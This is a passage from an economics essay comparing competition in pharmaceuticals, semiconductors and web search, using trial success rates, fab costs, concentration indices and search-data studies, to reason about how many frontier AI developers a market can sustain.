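Only five can enter, the same number as when there were no products. Five can also enter if price competition eliminates all profit from products. Intermediate systems attract many more competitors only if those competitors can still profit from them after others enter, perhaps because their products differ or their customers are slow to switch.

The entry cost *F* may also rise with product income. If it does, the number of teams grows only if *v* rises by more dollars than *F* does.

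The timing of the income also matters if teams cannot borrow freely. A newcomer has to pay the entry cost of 4 before its products earn 3, while an existing developer can use the 3 from its last system to help pay for its next one. This difference has no effect in the formula, which is based on the assumption that anyone with a profitable plan can raise the money. If investors are more cautious, product income protects existing developers as well as attracting new ones.

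Finally, the entry formula assumes that the teams are equally good and start together. When one team is ahead, a follower's decision also depends on whether it can overtake or copy the leader, and on whether being second is worthwhile.

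## Pharmaceuticals, where the payoff comes only at the end and many firms enter

A new medicine earns nothing from sales until a regulator approves it, so drug development is close to an all-or-nothing technology. Many companies still attempt it. According to Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026), companies outside the 20 largest completed 2,872 trials in 2025, or 63 per cent of the industry's total. This suggests that early income is not the only thing that attracts competitors.

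### Ten years of spending before the first sale

A company first looks for a promising molecule and tests it in cells and animals. Phase I trials then mainly check whether the drug is safe in people. Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on a much larger group of patients. If the results are good enough, the company applies for approval.

Most drugs fail before reaching the market. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47 per cent of drugs that entered Phase I passed it, as did 28 per cent in Phase II and 55 per cent in Phase III, and 92 per cent of those submitted for approval won it. Multiplied together, these rates give a drug entering Phase I a 6.7 per cent chance of reaching the market. Clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical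 Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

AI may be improving drugs' odds of success in clinical trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that small companies' AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I 75 per cent of the time and did no worse than others in Phase II. But the sample was small, and industry-wide success rates did not change in 2025.

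Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug vary widely. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, which uses data from 2000 to 2018, puts the average at $173 million. Adding the cost of failures raises this to $516 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* made the same adjustments for 38 drugs approved in 2019 and found a median of $708 million. The mean was $1.31 billion because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* cites an earlier estimate of $2.56 billion.

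A simple calculation shows why a company would enter at all. Suppose the three phases cost $10 million, $30 million and $100 million, an approved drug is worth $2 billion on the day of approval, and investors require 8 per cent a year. With Norstella's success rates, the project looks like this:

| Stage | Year | Chance of getting this far | Cost or value | Expected value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
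| Phase I | 0 | 100% | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Phase II | 2 | 47% | −$30 million | −$12.1 million |
| Phase III | 5 | 13.2% | −$100 million | −$9.0 million |
| Approval | 10 | 6.7% | $2 billion | $61.7 million |

The company expects to gain about $31 million, even though about 14 projects in 15 will fail, because it spends only $10 million at first and can stop when a trial goes badly. If it had to pay for all three phases whatever the results, it would expect to lose about $42 million. An all-or-nothing payoff is therefore much less of a barrier when a company can find out at low cost that a project will fail.

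### Rivals start before anyone has succeeded

*Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) concluded that companies developing drugs in the same class (a group of drugs that work in the same way) were racing one another, and that most were not copying a drug already on sale. The study examined when companies had filed patents and begun developing the drugs in new classes over five decades. Its conclusion differs from the view of the industry's critics, who often describe later drugs in a class as imitations of a proven success. A grant from the American drug industry's trade association paid for part of the work.

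DiMasi's centre at Tufts University later studied 40 classes whose first drug won American approval between 1998 and 2011. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports that 66 per cent of the later drugs had reached Phase I by the time the first one was approved. In classes whose first drug was approved between 2005 and 2011, 90 per cent of the later drugs had reached Phase I by then, 83 per cent Phase II and 57 per cent Phase III. The 90 per cent includes drugs in trials anywhere in the world and drugs whose makers had applied to start American trials (Applied Clinical Trials, 2015).

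The increase from 66 to 90 per cent may partly reflect the study's cut-off date. If the first drug in a class won approval in 2011, a company that started work only after seeing it succeed could hardly have finished by the time of the study. The latest classes would therefore include mostly fast followers. Even so, most later drugs in the full sample were already in human trials before the first drug in their class went on sale.

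The leader's time alone on the market has also become much shorter. It fell from an average of nine years in the 1960s to 2.3 years in the 2000s, according to Tufts figures in Applied Clinical Trials' *Me-Too's Struggle* (2010). The gap between the second drug and the third fell from 13.5 years to slightly more than one.

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, asked whether drug companies spend more on research when their rivals do. They used confidential data from ten large American and European companies, covering individual research programmes over more than 17 years. Rivals' spending was only weakly correlated, and the correlation disappeared once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for scientific opportunities open to everyone. Cockburn later wrote in *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Sussex and Marchant, 1999), a collection of conference papers, that a programme's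 spending depended almost entirely on what the company had spent on it the year before.

One company's discoveries also left opportunities for others. When a company's competitors produced 10 per cent more than the average number of important patents per dollar, the company itself was about 2 per cent more productive. Cockburn and Henderson interpret this as evidence of extensive spillovers. Cockburn concluded that drug research has "numerous prizes rather than one single winner-takes-all prize".

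These findings can be reconciled with DiMasi's. Companies that read the same scientific papers may start similar projects at about the same time without later matching one another's budgets. Cockburn and Henderson also studied only drug discovery, while the Tufts figures describe clinical trials, where rivalry may be stronger. Cockburn pointed out that a company that falls too far behind may also give up, as in some race models, which would make companies' spending look unrelated.

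### What a long wait does to investment

The wait itself deters investment. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) measured this effect in cancer research. Regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients already survive for many years. For example, a trial in advanced prostate cancer took three years, while one in early prostate cancer took 18. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

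Budish and colleagues sorted patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer and counted the trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 per cent fewer trials. Fewer than 500 trials were for preventing cancer, compared with more than 17,000 for treating cancers that had returned after treatment.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers attract fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. They looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, where regulators accept improved blood counts and similar measures as evidence, so companies don't have to wait for survival data. Longer survival did not reduce the number of trials for these cancers, and they had about 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates.

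Private investment was more sensitive to the wait than public investment. For each 10-point rise in survival, the number of privately financed trials fell by about 4.4 per cent more than the number of publicly financed ones. However, the data didn't record who paid for about half the trials. Patents may explain some of the difference. A company usually files for a patent when it invents a drug, and the 20-year term runs throughout the trials, so longer trials leave less time to sell the drug under patent. Impatient managers or investors could have the same effect, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

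Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that one more year of waiting for income reduces research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. If the effect compounded, a five-year delay would cut investment by 30 to 73 per cent. This is the best evidence from the industry that earlier income would attract more competitors, although some firms enter even when income comes late.

### Why one winner leaves room for others

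In the 1990s the largest drug companies each had between 3 and 6 per cent of the world market, according to a chapter by John Sutton in Sussex and Marchant's collection. If no company had more than 6 per cent, the HHI could not have been above 600. Sutton attributes this to drugs, like flow meters, forming many separate markets, since someone who needs an aspirin will not buy an ulcer drug, however good it is.

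Past success also gave companies little advantage in finding the next drug. Sutton compared the 50 best-selling drugs of 1960, 1973 and 1986 and found 26 new best-sellers in chemical families that already had one. Only seven of these came from a company that had sold a best-seller in the same family 13 years earlier. Sutton likened this kind of research to buying lottery tickets. A company with ten tickets has a 50 per cent chance of winning against ten rivals with one ticket each, but only 10 per cent against 90 such rivals.

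Patents protect the firm that wins the race to develop a drug, but rivals can often sell a different molecule with the same effect. SmithKline introduced the ulcer drug Tagamet in 1976. Glaxo then developed Zantac, a different molecule that blocks stomach acid in the same way. It took five years instead of the usual ten because Glaxo ran several stages of testing at once. American regulators thought Zantac added little or nothing to existing treatments, but patients could take it less often, and Glaxo promoted it with an enormous sales campaign. Zantac overtook Tagamet in American sales in 1987 and had 42 per cent of the world market by the end of the decade. The third drug of this type reached 12 per cent and the fourth only 2 per cent.

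Followers kept arriving even as prices became more competitive. In the same collection, Adrian Towse and Trevor Leighton examined 81 follower drugs in 19 British drug classes. From 1969 to 1979, two-thirds of the followers cost more than 1.5 times as much as the market leader. From 1990 to 1998, 70 per cent cost the same as the leader or less. Entering later was evidently still worthwhile, perhaps because patients respond differently to similar drugs and doctors often have to try several.

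### Selling a drug before it works

A company can earn money from an unapproved drug by selling it to another company. In a licensing deal, the buyer typically pays an up-front fee for the right to develop the drug, *milestone payments* when it passes agreed stages, and royalties if it reaches the market. Alternatively, the buyer can acquire the whole company.

In the earlier example, a drug that has just passed Phase I is worth about $101 million, even though it has no sales and will probably never reach the market. If its developer sells each drug that passes Phase I, it can break even on average at a price of only $25 million. It needs to raise $10 million for each attempt, and someone else pays for the larger trials. In Citeline's *Drug Approval Rates Grow With Deal Up-Fronts*, an analysis of nearly a decade of licensing deals, almost half of the deals that led to an approved drug had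 up-front payments below $25 million.

This market lets sellers earn money from a drug before it is finished, even though the drug itself pays off only at the end. Buyers pay because they hope the finished drug will succeed, and they would stop if they lost that hope. The market was growing in 2025, when deals between drug companies increased and those between Chinese and foreign companies reached a record, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

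When a large company buys a small one's drug, the deal adds to the number of firms that have tried to develop drugs but may not add to the number of independent sellers.

### Obesity drugs

The biggest current contest is over GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and blood sugar. The IQVIA Institute says they have contributed significantly to the growth in American medicine spending since 2020.

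The lead in GLP-1 drugs has changed hands. The American companies Amylin and Eli Lilly won approval for the first one, a diabetes treatment, in 2005. The Danish company Novo Nordisk took the lead in obesity drugs with Saxenda in 2014 and the much more effective Wegovy in June 2021. Lilly's Zepbound followed in November 2023, 29 months after Wegovy, though doctors had been able to prescribe the same molecule as a diabetes drug since May 2022. In a trial that Lilly sponsored, Zepbound was more effective, with patients losing an average of 20.2 per cent of their body weight, compared with 13.7 per cent on Wegovy.

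By the third quarter of 2025, Lilly had about 58 per cent of American prescriptions for this family of diabetes and obesity drugs, and Novo Nordisk had nearly all the rest. Those shares give an HHI of about 5,100. Many other companies are developing competing drugs, often ones they bought unfinished. Roche agreed in 2023 to pay $2.7 billion up front for Carmot Therapeutics, which had no approved drug. Pfizer bought Metsera, which also had none, for up to $10 billion in November 2025, after abandoning its own obesity pill that spring.

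Obesity drugs are a less clear example of an all-or-nothing technology than most medicines, because both leaders had already sold weaker GLP-1 drugs for diabetes. Those drugs gave them income, factories and years of experience with similar molecules, and the two companies took almost the entire market. This fits better with the view that useful intermediate products fund a race only a few firms can afford than with the view that they attract many close rivals. The many other companies with drugs in clinical trials may still change the result.

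### What carries over to AI

AI developers also draw on published science, and they can test methods on small models before paying to train a large one. These tests limit early losses much as Phase I trials do for drug companies. Investors have also backed AI companies that had no product, so a distant payoff need not keep newcomers out of AI, just as it does not keep them out of pharmaceuticals.

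Patents are a major difference between pharmaceuticals and AI. A drug patent stops rivals from selling the same molecule for years after approval, so a successful company can recover its costs even though the molecule is public knowledge. The main patent on semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, expired in China and India in March 2026 but protects it in the United States until about 2032. AI developers rely mostly on secrecy, which protects them less well and also makes unfinished work harder to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. A patent lets a drug company show buyers its molecule and trial results without losing control of the drug.

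The number of separate prizes matters even more. Suppose ten equally good companies compete and chance alone decides who wins. If there is only one prize, nine of them get nothing, but if there are 20, about nine win at least one. Diseases divide the drug market into many such contests, whereas a company can sell one general AI model to customers in law, programming and customer service. The closest parallel to frontier AI may therefore be the market for obesity drugs alone, where patients want much the same thing and the better drug quickly took the lead.

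## Semiconductors, where every generation sells and few leading makers remain

Unlike most medicines, chips earned money from the start. The first commercial transistors went into hearing aids in the early 1950s, and their sales helped pay for the better ones that later went into radios and computers. Transistors were also cheap to copy. In 1952 AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, licensed it to about 40 companies for $25,000 each. Early income and easy copying should produce many close rivals, and for decades the industry had them. Today only three companies compete to make the most advanced processors. The history of chips is a test of whether income from every generation can keep many companies in a field when each generation costs more than the last.

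### Generations, factories and foundries

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries microscopic switches called transistors. *Logic chips* use them to calculate, and *memory chips* use them to store data. A *generation*, or *node*, is a method of making chips. The OECD describes a full generation as a significant advance, with much smaller features and major changes to the process. Companies name generations by a length in nanometres, such as 130nm or 5nm, with lower numbers for newer generations. These numbers no longer measure any real part of the chip, so one company's 3nm may not match another's.

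A chip factory, or *fab*, prints many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A fab can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). A *leading-edge* fab uses the newest generation of manufacturing process. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest calls a process leading-edge if it entered mass production within roughly the past two years.

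A *foundry* makes chips to other companies' designs. Apple, Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the largest foundry, makes chips for all three.

### Fewer makers and more expensive factories

Two sources count the leading-edge makers at the start of the century. Semiconductor Engineering's *Regaining The Edge In U.S. Chip Manufacturing* uses figures from the consultancy IBS, while Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018) gives a higher number for a year or two later. The Hoover Institution, an American research institute, and Yole Group, a market research firm, provide counts for recent years. The table lists these counts alongside factory costs, including estimates from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) and from *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a report by the consultancy Creative Strategies.

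| Generation and date | Makers of leading-edge logic chips | Cost of a new factory |
|---|---|---|
| 130nm, 2001 | 18 (Semiconductor Engineering) | about $2 billion (Semiconductor Engineering) |
| 2002–03 | 25 (Thompson and Spanuth) | about $2 billion, as above |
| 2014–16 | 4 (Thompson and Spanuth) | about $6 billion, worked back from the 2017 figure |
| 7nm, 2018 | 3 (Thompson and Spanuth) | $7 billion in 2017 (Thompson and Spanuth) |
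| Below 10nm, 2023 | 3 (Hoover Institution) | $15–20 billion in 2021 (Semiconductor Industry Association) |
| 2nm, from late 2025 | 3 (Yole Group) | $28–30 billion (Creative Strategies) |

The factories differ in size, and the industry association's figure includes operating costs, so the table shows the direction of costs more reliably than their exact pace. Whichever early count is right, at least five in six of the leading makers have left the frontier. GlobalFoundries, an American company owned mainly by Abu Dhabi, was the last to leave when it abandoned its 7nm generation in 2018. TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained.

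Thompson and Spanuth attribute the small number of leading makers to costs rising faster than sales. The cost of a new generation of chips, including its development, rose by about 13 per cent a year, while the industry's sales grew by 5 per cent. They expected weaker companies to leave and the rest to spread their costs over more chips.

But rising costs alone can't explain such a large fall. Under Sutton's formula for costs that firms do not choose, these growth rates would have reduced 25 makers to about 15 by 2014–16. Even if the number of makers had fallen in direct proportion to sales divided by cost, about ten would have remained, but only four did.

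Rivalry over quality, as in Sutton's main theory, probably explains part of the difference. Foundries explain another part, because they made it easier for companies to give up manufacturing at the frontier. AMD sold its factories in 2009 and kept selling processors that other companies made. Achilles, Peinert and Rangel (2024), in *Reshoring and Restoring*, blame mergers and business practices more than scale. Their explanation could be partly right, since it is consistent with the arithmetic.

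### How one generation pays for the next

Early buyers of a chip pay for the work on a better one, which attracts more buyers. Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories in about a decade, according to Thompson and Spanuth. *Why Chipmaking Defies Old Antitrust Rules*, from the American think tank ICLE, reports that TSMC has put roughly 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue into capital spending since 2009. In 2022 more than half of that revenue came from recent products, the 7nm and 5nm lines, the older of which was about four years old.

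The company that sells the most wafers gains the most from this cycle. In 2018 it cost about $7 billion to develop a new generation and get it into production, not counting the factory. A company with three years to recover that sum would need about $3,900 from each wafer if it made 50,000 wafers a month, and about $19,400 if it made 10,000. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that a 7nm wafer sold for $9,346 in 2020, so at that price the smaller company would lose money even before paying for its factory, materials and staff.

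A company that falls behind has trouble winning its customers back. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that designers fit each chip to one foundry's process, using a kit of design rules from that foundry. Moving the chip to another foundry means redoing much of that work. According to ICLE, falling behind by one generation can cost a company customers for years. With fewer orders, the company has less money for its next attempt, and eventually it decides to stay with the generation it has.

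Intel, however, lost its lead in the industry within about six years, despite its size and the money it earned from earlier generations. In 2012 it began selling chips with a new kind of upright transistor, more than three years before TSMC mass-produced its own version. But Intel's 10nm generation arrived about three years late, and by the third quarter of 2018 TSMC was already mass-producing 7nm chips, which were roughly equivalent to Intel's. TSMC had gained enormous volume from smartphone processors, a market Intel had largely missed.

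### The leading makers in 2026

TSMC had over 60 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking in 2024 and made 90 per cent of advanced chips, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025). The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online book and therefore a weaker source, has more recent shares of the contract market:

- TSMC, 67 to 70 per cent;
- Samsung, about 7 per cent;
- China's SMIC, 5.3 per cent;
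- Taiwan's UMC, 4.4 per cent;
- GlobalFoundries, 3.9 per cent.

These shares give an HHI of roughly 4,600 to 5,000, about the same as in a market split equally between two firms. They exclude the processors Intel makes for itself. Epoch AI notes that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, so that market is even more concentrated.

The three leading chipmakers, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, all began making their 2nm-class chips in the second half of 2025, but the date of first production can be a poor guide to how far apart companies are. Samsung announced its first 3nm production in June 2022, six months before TSMC, but then struggled with its *yield*, the proportion of chips that work. TSMC became the only foundry to sell 3nm chips in large volumes.

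SMIC is much further behind. In 2022 it generally wasn't selling chips below 10nm, apart from one for mining cryptocurrency. In August 2023 a Huawei phone went on sale with a 7nm processor from SMIC, five years after TSMC began mass-producing that generation.

The Japanese company Rapidus, founded in 2022, made its first 2nm test transistors in July 2025 and plans mass production in 2027, about two years behind TSMC. Rapidus is trying to enter at the frontier without having sold an earlier generation, so it has had no income from earlier chips to fund development.

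### Makers that stopped and stayed in business

Some chipmakers that left the frontier have stayed in business. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would stop developing its own manufacturing processes for the most advanced digital chips. In 2024 it earned $4.8 billion in profit on sales of $15.6 billion, mostly from chips that handle power and signals and do not need the newest generation. UMC and GlobalFoundries also left the frontier. UMC made a profit of about $1.5 billion in 2024. GlobalFoundries earned about $1 billion in 2023 but made a loss in 2024, when it wrote down the value of older investments.

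Almost all electrical products still create demand for older generations of chips. LaPedus writes in *TSMC, China Foundries Ramp Up New Fabs For Mature Nodes* that cars, appliances, medical equipment and even smartphones contain them, and that foundries are building new factories to make them. Generations from 90nm to 180nm remain popular for managing power. The consultant Jonathan Goldberg cites data showing that over 90 per cent of the world's chip capacity runs at 10nm or older. That figure somewhat overstates the share of older generations, because the newest memory chips are also labelled above 10nm.

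Many buyers have little reason to move to a newer generation. CSET calculated that an equivalent large chip would cost $233 at 7nm and $238 at 5nm. The 5nm chip would be faster and use less power, but a washing machine doesn't need either improvement. An older factory is also cheap to run once its owner has recovered the cost of building it, and some companies avoid paying that cost in full by buying somewhat older factories second-hand. An article on the engineering website EmbeddedRelated describes this as one of two ways to succeed in the industry, along with building costly leading-edge factories.

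Older generations of chips support many more firms than the frontier does. Sales of older chips keep these firms in business, but most don't return to making the most advanced ones, because a company that sells 40nm chips at a profit would have to risk many times that profit on a 2nm factory.

### Learning from one's own production and from rivals'

Chipmakers also become more efficient with practice. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90 per cent of output may be faulty, and experience can bring that below 10 per cent. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured how much firms learn from their own production and how much from their rivals'. They used each firm's quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992, and inferred costs from prices and market shares.

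Costs fell by about 20 per cent each time a firm's experience doubled. An extra chip of its own taught a firm about three times as much as an extra chip made by a rival. In simplified form, a firm's experience is

*E* = own past output + 0.3 × rivals' past output

Suppose the industry has made 1,000 million chips, of which the leader made 300 million and a follower 100 million. Including what each learns from other firms' production, the leader has experience equivalent to making 510 million chips and the follower 370 million, so the follower's costs are about 11 per cent higher than the leader's. If firms learned nothing from one another, the follower's costs would be 42 per cent higher. Spillovers shrink the leader's advantage but don't remove it. Firms learned as easily from foreign firms as from those in their own country, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others.

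Experience making one generation of chips helped much less with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful carry-over in only two of the seven generations. Newcomers therefore had repeated chances to enter. When memory makers moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms entered and five left. At the next generation, four entered and three left.

Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, and found instead that learning carried over between generations throughout. He too found that firms learned mainly from their own production. Irwin and Klenow also had no data on research spending after production began, so their result does not mean that a newcomer could skip years of research. The openings for newcomers did not last. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that by 2026 three firms supplied essentially all of the high-bandwidth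 memory that AI chips need, and calculates an HHI of 4,174 for that market.

### How AMD affected Intel

A close follower may push the leader to work harder, or it may take away the profit that pays for the leader's research. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, examined this with data on PC processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD together had about 95 per cent of sales. They modelled both companies' pricing and research, along with customers' decisions about when to upgrade, fitted the model to the data, and then removed AMD from it.

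In the model, Intel improves its processors 4.2 per cent faster without AMD, but it also charges 50 per cent more, and consumers lose about $12 billion a year. Intel alone invests $1.7 billion a quarter, twice as much as the two companies together invest when they compete. Processors last, and 82 per cent of PC purchases in 2004 replaced an older machine, so a monopolist had to keep improving its chips to persuade people to upgrade. Higher prices also made each upgrade more profitable.

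The result depends on those replacement sales. If there were enough first-time buyers, two competitors would innovate faster than one. The 4.2 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to AI, where the number of users has grown quickly and most customers pay to use a model rather than to own a copy.

The model's implications for spillovers are more useful for AI. AMD and Intel licensed many technologies to each other, which helped whichever company was behind to catch up. When Goettler and Gordon remove this help from a contest between two equally capable firms, one eventually falls so far behind that it stops innovating. The leader then also invests less, because nobody threatens it. This agrees with the race models in which some copying keeps a follower in the race.

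### Subsidies and export controls

Governments now help pay for leading-edge chip production. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside money for new factories, and the Commerce Department expected to award about $28 billion of it for leading-edge logic and memory chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) found that making chips in the United States may cost 30 to 45 per cent more than elsewhere, partly because other governments also subsidise their factories. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommended dividing the leading-edge money among Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which would support three producers whether or not the market could.

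Intel's manufacturing division lost about $13 billion in 2024. In July 2025 the company warned that it might stop developing leading-edge chip technology if it found no large outside customer for the generation after 2nm. A month later the US government agreed to turn $8.9 billion of grants and other funding into a stake of about 10 per cent. Rapidus depends even more on the state. Its eight founding companies put in about $50 million, while the Japanese government had committed around $11 billion by 2025.

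Heavy spending has not brought leading-edge chipmaking to every region. Public and private investors have committed over €52 billion to chip factories under the European Union's programme, yet the EU still relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5nm, according to the Council of the EU. Intel cancelled a factory in Magdeburg in 2025 even though Germany had offered about €10 billion towards it.

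Export controls both hinder SMIC and help it survive. The most advanced factories print chips with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell these machines to China, so SMIC must print small features with older equipment and more steps, which raises its costs. But other controls stop Chinese companies from buying many advanced chips abroad, which, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* points out, gives them a reason to develop suppliers at home. SMIC therefore has customers who might otherwise choose TSMC. It also receives a share of the tens of billions of dollars that China has spent on its chip industry.

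The number of frontier makers, now three, therefore depends partly on political choices. Without state support, Intel might already have stopped making frontier chips, and Rapidus would probably not exist. In 2018 Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, if current trends continued, the frontier would have room for only one manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They presented this as a sign that the trends could not continue. Sales grew faster than they assumed, at about 8 per cent a year between 2016 and 2024.

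### How a chip factory differs from a trained model

The chip industry is good evidence that many companies enter early and their number later falls, and that sales of each useful generation finance a race only a few can afford. It gives less support to the idea that a leader keeps pulling away, because Intel's large lead disappeared. The fall in numbers was also slow. Half a century after AT&T's licences, about 20 companies could still make the newest chips, and most of the companies that dropped out did so in the next 15 years.

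AI developers may stay closer together in capability than chipmakers because a model is much easier to copy. A follower can download an open-weight model or train its own on answers from a leader's model. A chip factory's capabilities depend partly on scarce machines and partly on the experience of the people who run them, which helps explain why SMIC took five years to match a chip generation even with generous state funding.

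The same ease of copying makes it harder for an AI developer to stay in business behind the frontier. A carmaker that has designed a 90nm chip into its brakes will keep ordering that chip for years. A company that uses an old AI model can often switch to a better and cheaper one with a small change to its software, and the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. A developer that stops training frontier models therefore can't count on decades of income from its old ones. It may do better to build products on another developer's model, much as AMD gave up its factories and became a customer of TSMC.

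Limited capacity also helps weaker chipmakers. TSMC can't make more wafers than its factories allow, so some customers go to Samsung. A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, but it needs chips to run each copy. While those chips are scarce, the leading developer may also have to leave some customers to its rivals.

So far, AI models are much less concentrated than chipmaking. Akimitsu puts the HHI for the use of frontier models at about 1,150 in 2026, compared with 10,000 for the machines that print leading-edge chips. Even Du's higher estimate for a similar market is less than half the figure for foundries. The difference may only reflect AI's earlier stage. The cost of a new chip generation rose by 13 per cent a year while the number of makers collapsed, whereas spending on computing for frontier AI systems roughly tripled each year. If AI sales stop keeping up with these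 costs, the number of frontier developers could fall within a few years instead of a few decades.

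## Web search, which was useful from the start and came to be dominated by one firm

A search engine may learn from everyone who uses it, much as chipmakers learn from what they produce. Each query shows what someone was looking for, and each click shows which result they chose. If that learning is strong enough, a product that is useful from the start favours the firm with the most users, and rivals may drop out even where entry is cheap. Web search is a well-documented test of this because the US government's case against Google made a lot of evidence public.

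### From a dozen search engines to one

In the late 1990s about a dozen companies ran general search engines, including Lycos, Excite, Infoseek, HotBot and AltaVista. People found these engines useful at once, and the companies earned money from advertising. Two Stanford students founded Google in 1998, nearly three years after AltaVista opened, with almost no users to learn from. Their advantage was a ranking method called PageRank, which treats a link from one page to another as a vote. Votes count for more when they come from pages that attract many links themselves. Because links are public, Google could rank pages without much data on what users clicked.

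Google took years to dominate web search. In July 2005 the research firm comScore put Google's share of American searches at about 37 per cent, ahead of Yahoo with 30 and Microsoft's MSN with 16. Those shares give an HHI of at least 2,500. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Google handled 80 per cent of American queries in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing was second with about 6 per cent. By then the HHI was about 8,000. The comScore figures are not strictly comparable with the court's, so part of the rise between 2005 and 2009 may come from the change of source.

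Google overtook older rivals that had more users, so having the most users does not always decide which search engine wins. User data may still have helped Google keep its lead.

### How use might improve the results

Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a court document that describes the proposed feedback loop. User data improves the results, and better results attract more users and make advertisements more profitable. More users attract advertisers, whose money pays for further investment and for default placements, which bring in more data.

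The loop's power depends on how strongly each step leads to the next. Suppose that gaining one point of market share improves the results enough to attract another *g* points. Those points attract *g*² more, and so on, so the total gain is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.5, the loop doubles any initial gain. If *g* reaches 1, the gains never die out and the market tips to one firm.

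In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) estimated the two main links, from data to quality and from quality to users. For the first link, they used Bing's records to follow 43,991 queries for a year each, choosing queries that Bing had no record of from the previous year. They measured quality by the proportion of people who clicked the top result. Clicks can also change for reasons other than quality. For example, people who search for a news story on the first day want to read more of it than people who search later. The researchers therefore counted only the changes they could predict from which page Bing placed at the top.

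Estimates by Allcott and colleagues imply that each tenfold increase in searches for a query raises Bing's click rate for that query by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The second to tenth searches together raise the rate more than three-quarters as much as the 900 searches that take a query from 100 to 1,000. With all of Google's data, Bing's overall click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. Two earlier studies that they cite for comparison found gains of similar size.

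Even with such steeply diminishing returns, the leader keeps some advantage because many queries are rare. Nearly 39 per cent of Bing's searches are for queries that people type fewer than 100 times a year. If the leader has handled a query 1,000 times and a newcomer has handled it once, the newcomer's estimated click rate is nearly five points lower.

The second link appears to be weak too. In an experiment, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they were paying to use it. Those people noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which could have been chance, though the true effect might be as large as nine points. In a simulation that combined the two links, the loop added only about 1 per cent to the effect of any change in market share, so *g* is about 0.01.

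Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. It relies on new queries and covers only the benefits of query and click data. Bing already had a great deal of data when they studied it, so the loop may have been stronger when the industry was young and may still matter more to a newcomer than to Bing. Microsoft supplied the records, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

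Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's case, gave user data more weight. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) quotes his conclusion that rivals without enough queries had "remained at a persistent competitive disadvantage". He was judging whether Google's contracts had harmed competition, and they could have done so even if the feedback loop from user data wasn't strong enough to tip the market by itself.

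### Paid placement and habit

A browser or phone uses its *default* search engine until somebody changes the setting. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default. That was about 18 per cent of its advertising revenue and nearly four times all its other search-specific costs. Bing's advertising revenue was less than $12 billion in 2022, so Bing could not have matched the payments from its own income. In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through these agreements, although he found that its search engine was the best in the industry.

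Defaults work partly through habit, and a field experiment helps separate the effects of defaults and habit from those of user data. In spring 2024 Allcott and colleagues recruited American desktop users through an online survey panel. For two months, the 1,461 people in the final sample kept a browser extension that recorded their searches. At the start, 96 per cent of them used Google for most of their searches.

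When the researchers asked Google users to choose a default, only 1.2 per cent switched to Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent accepted. When this group was asked to choose again after the two weeks, without payment, a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. They made up about 19 per cent of everyone who received the offer, and the main difference between them and the first group is that they had tried Bing. In a follow-up survey, two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

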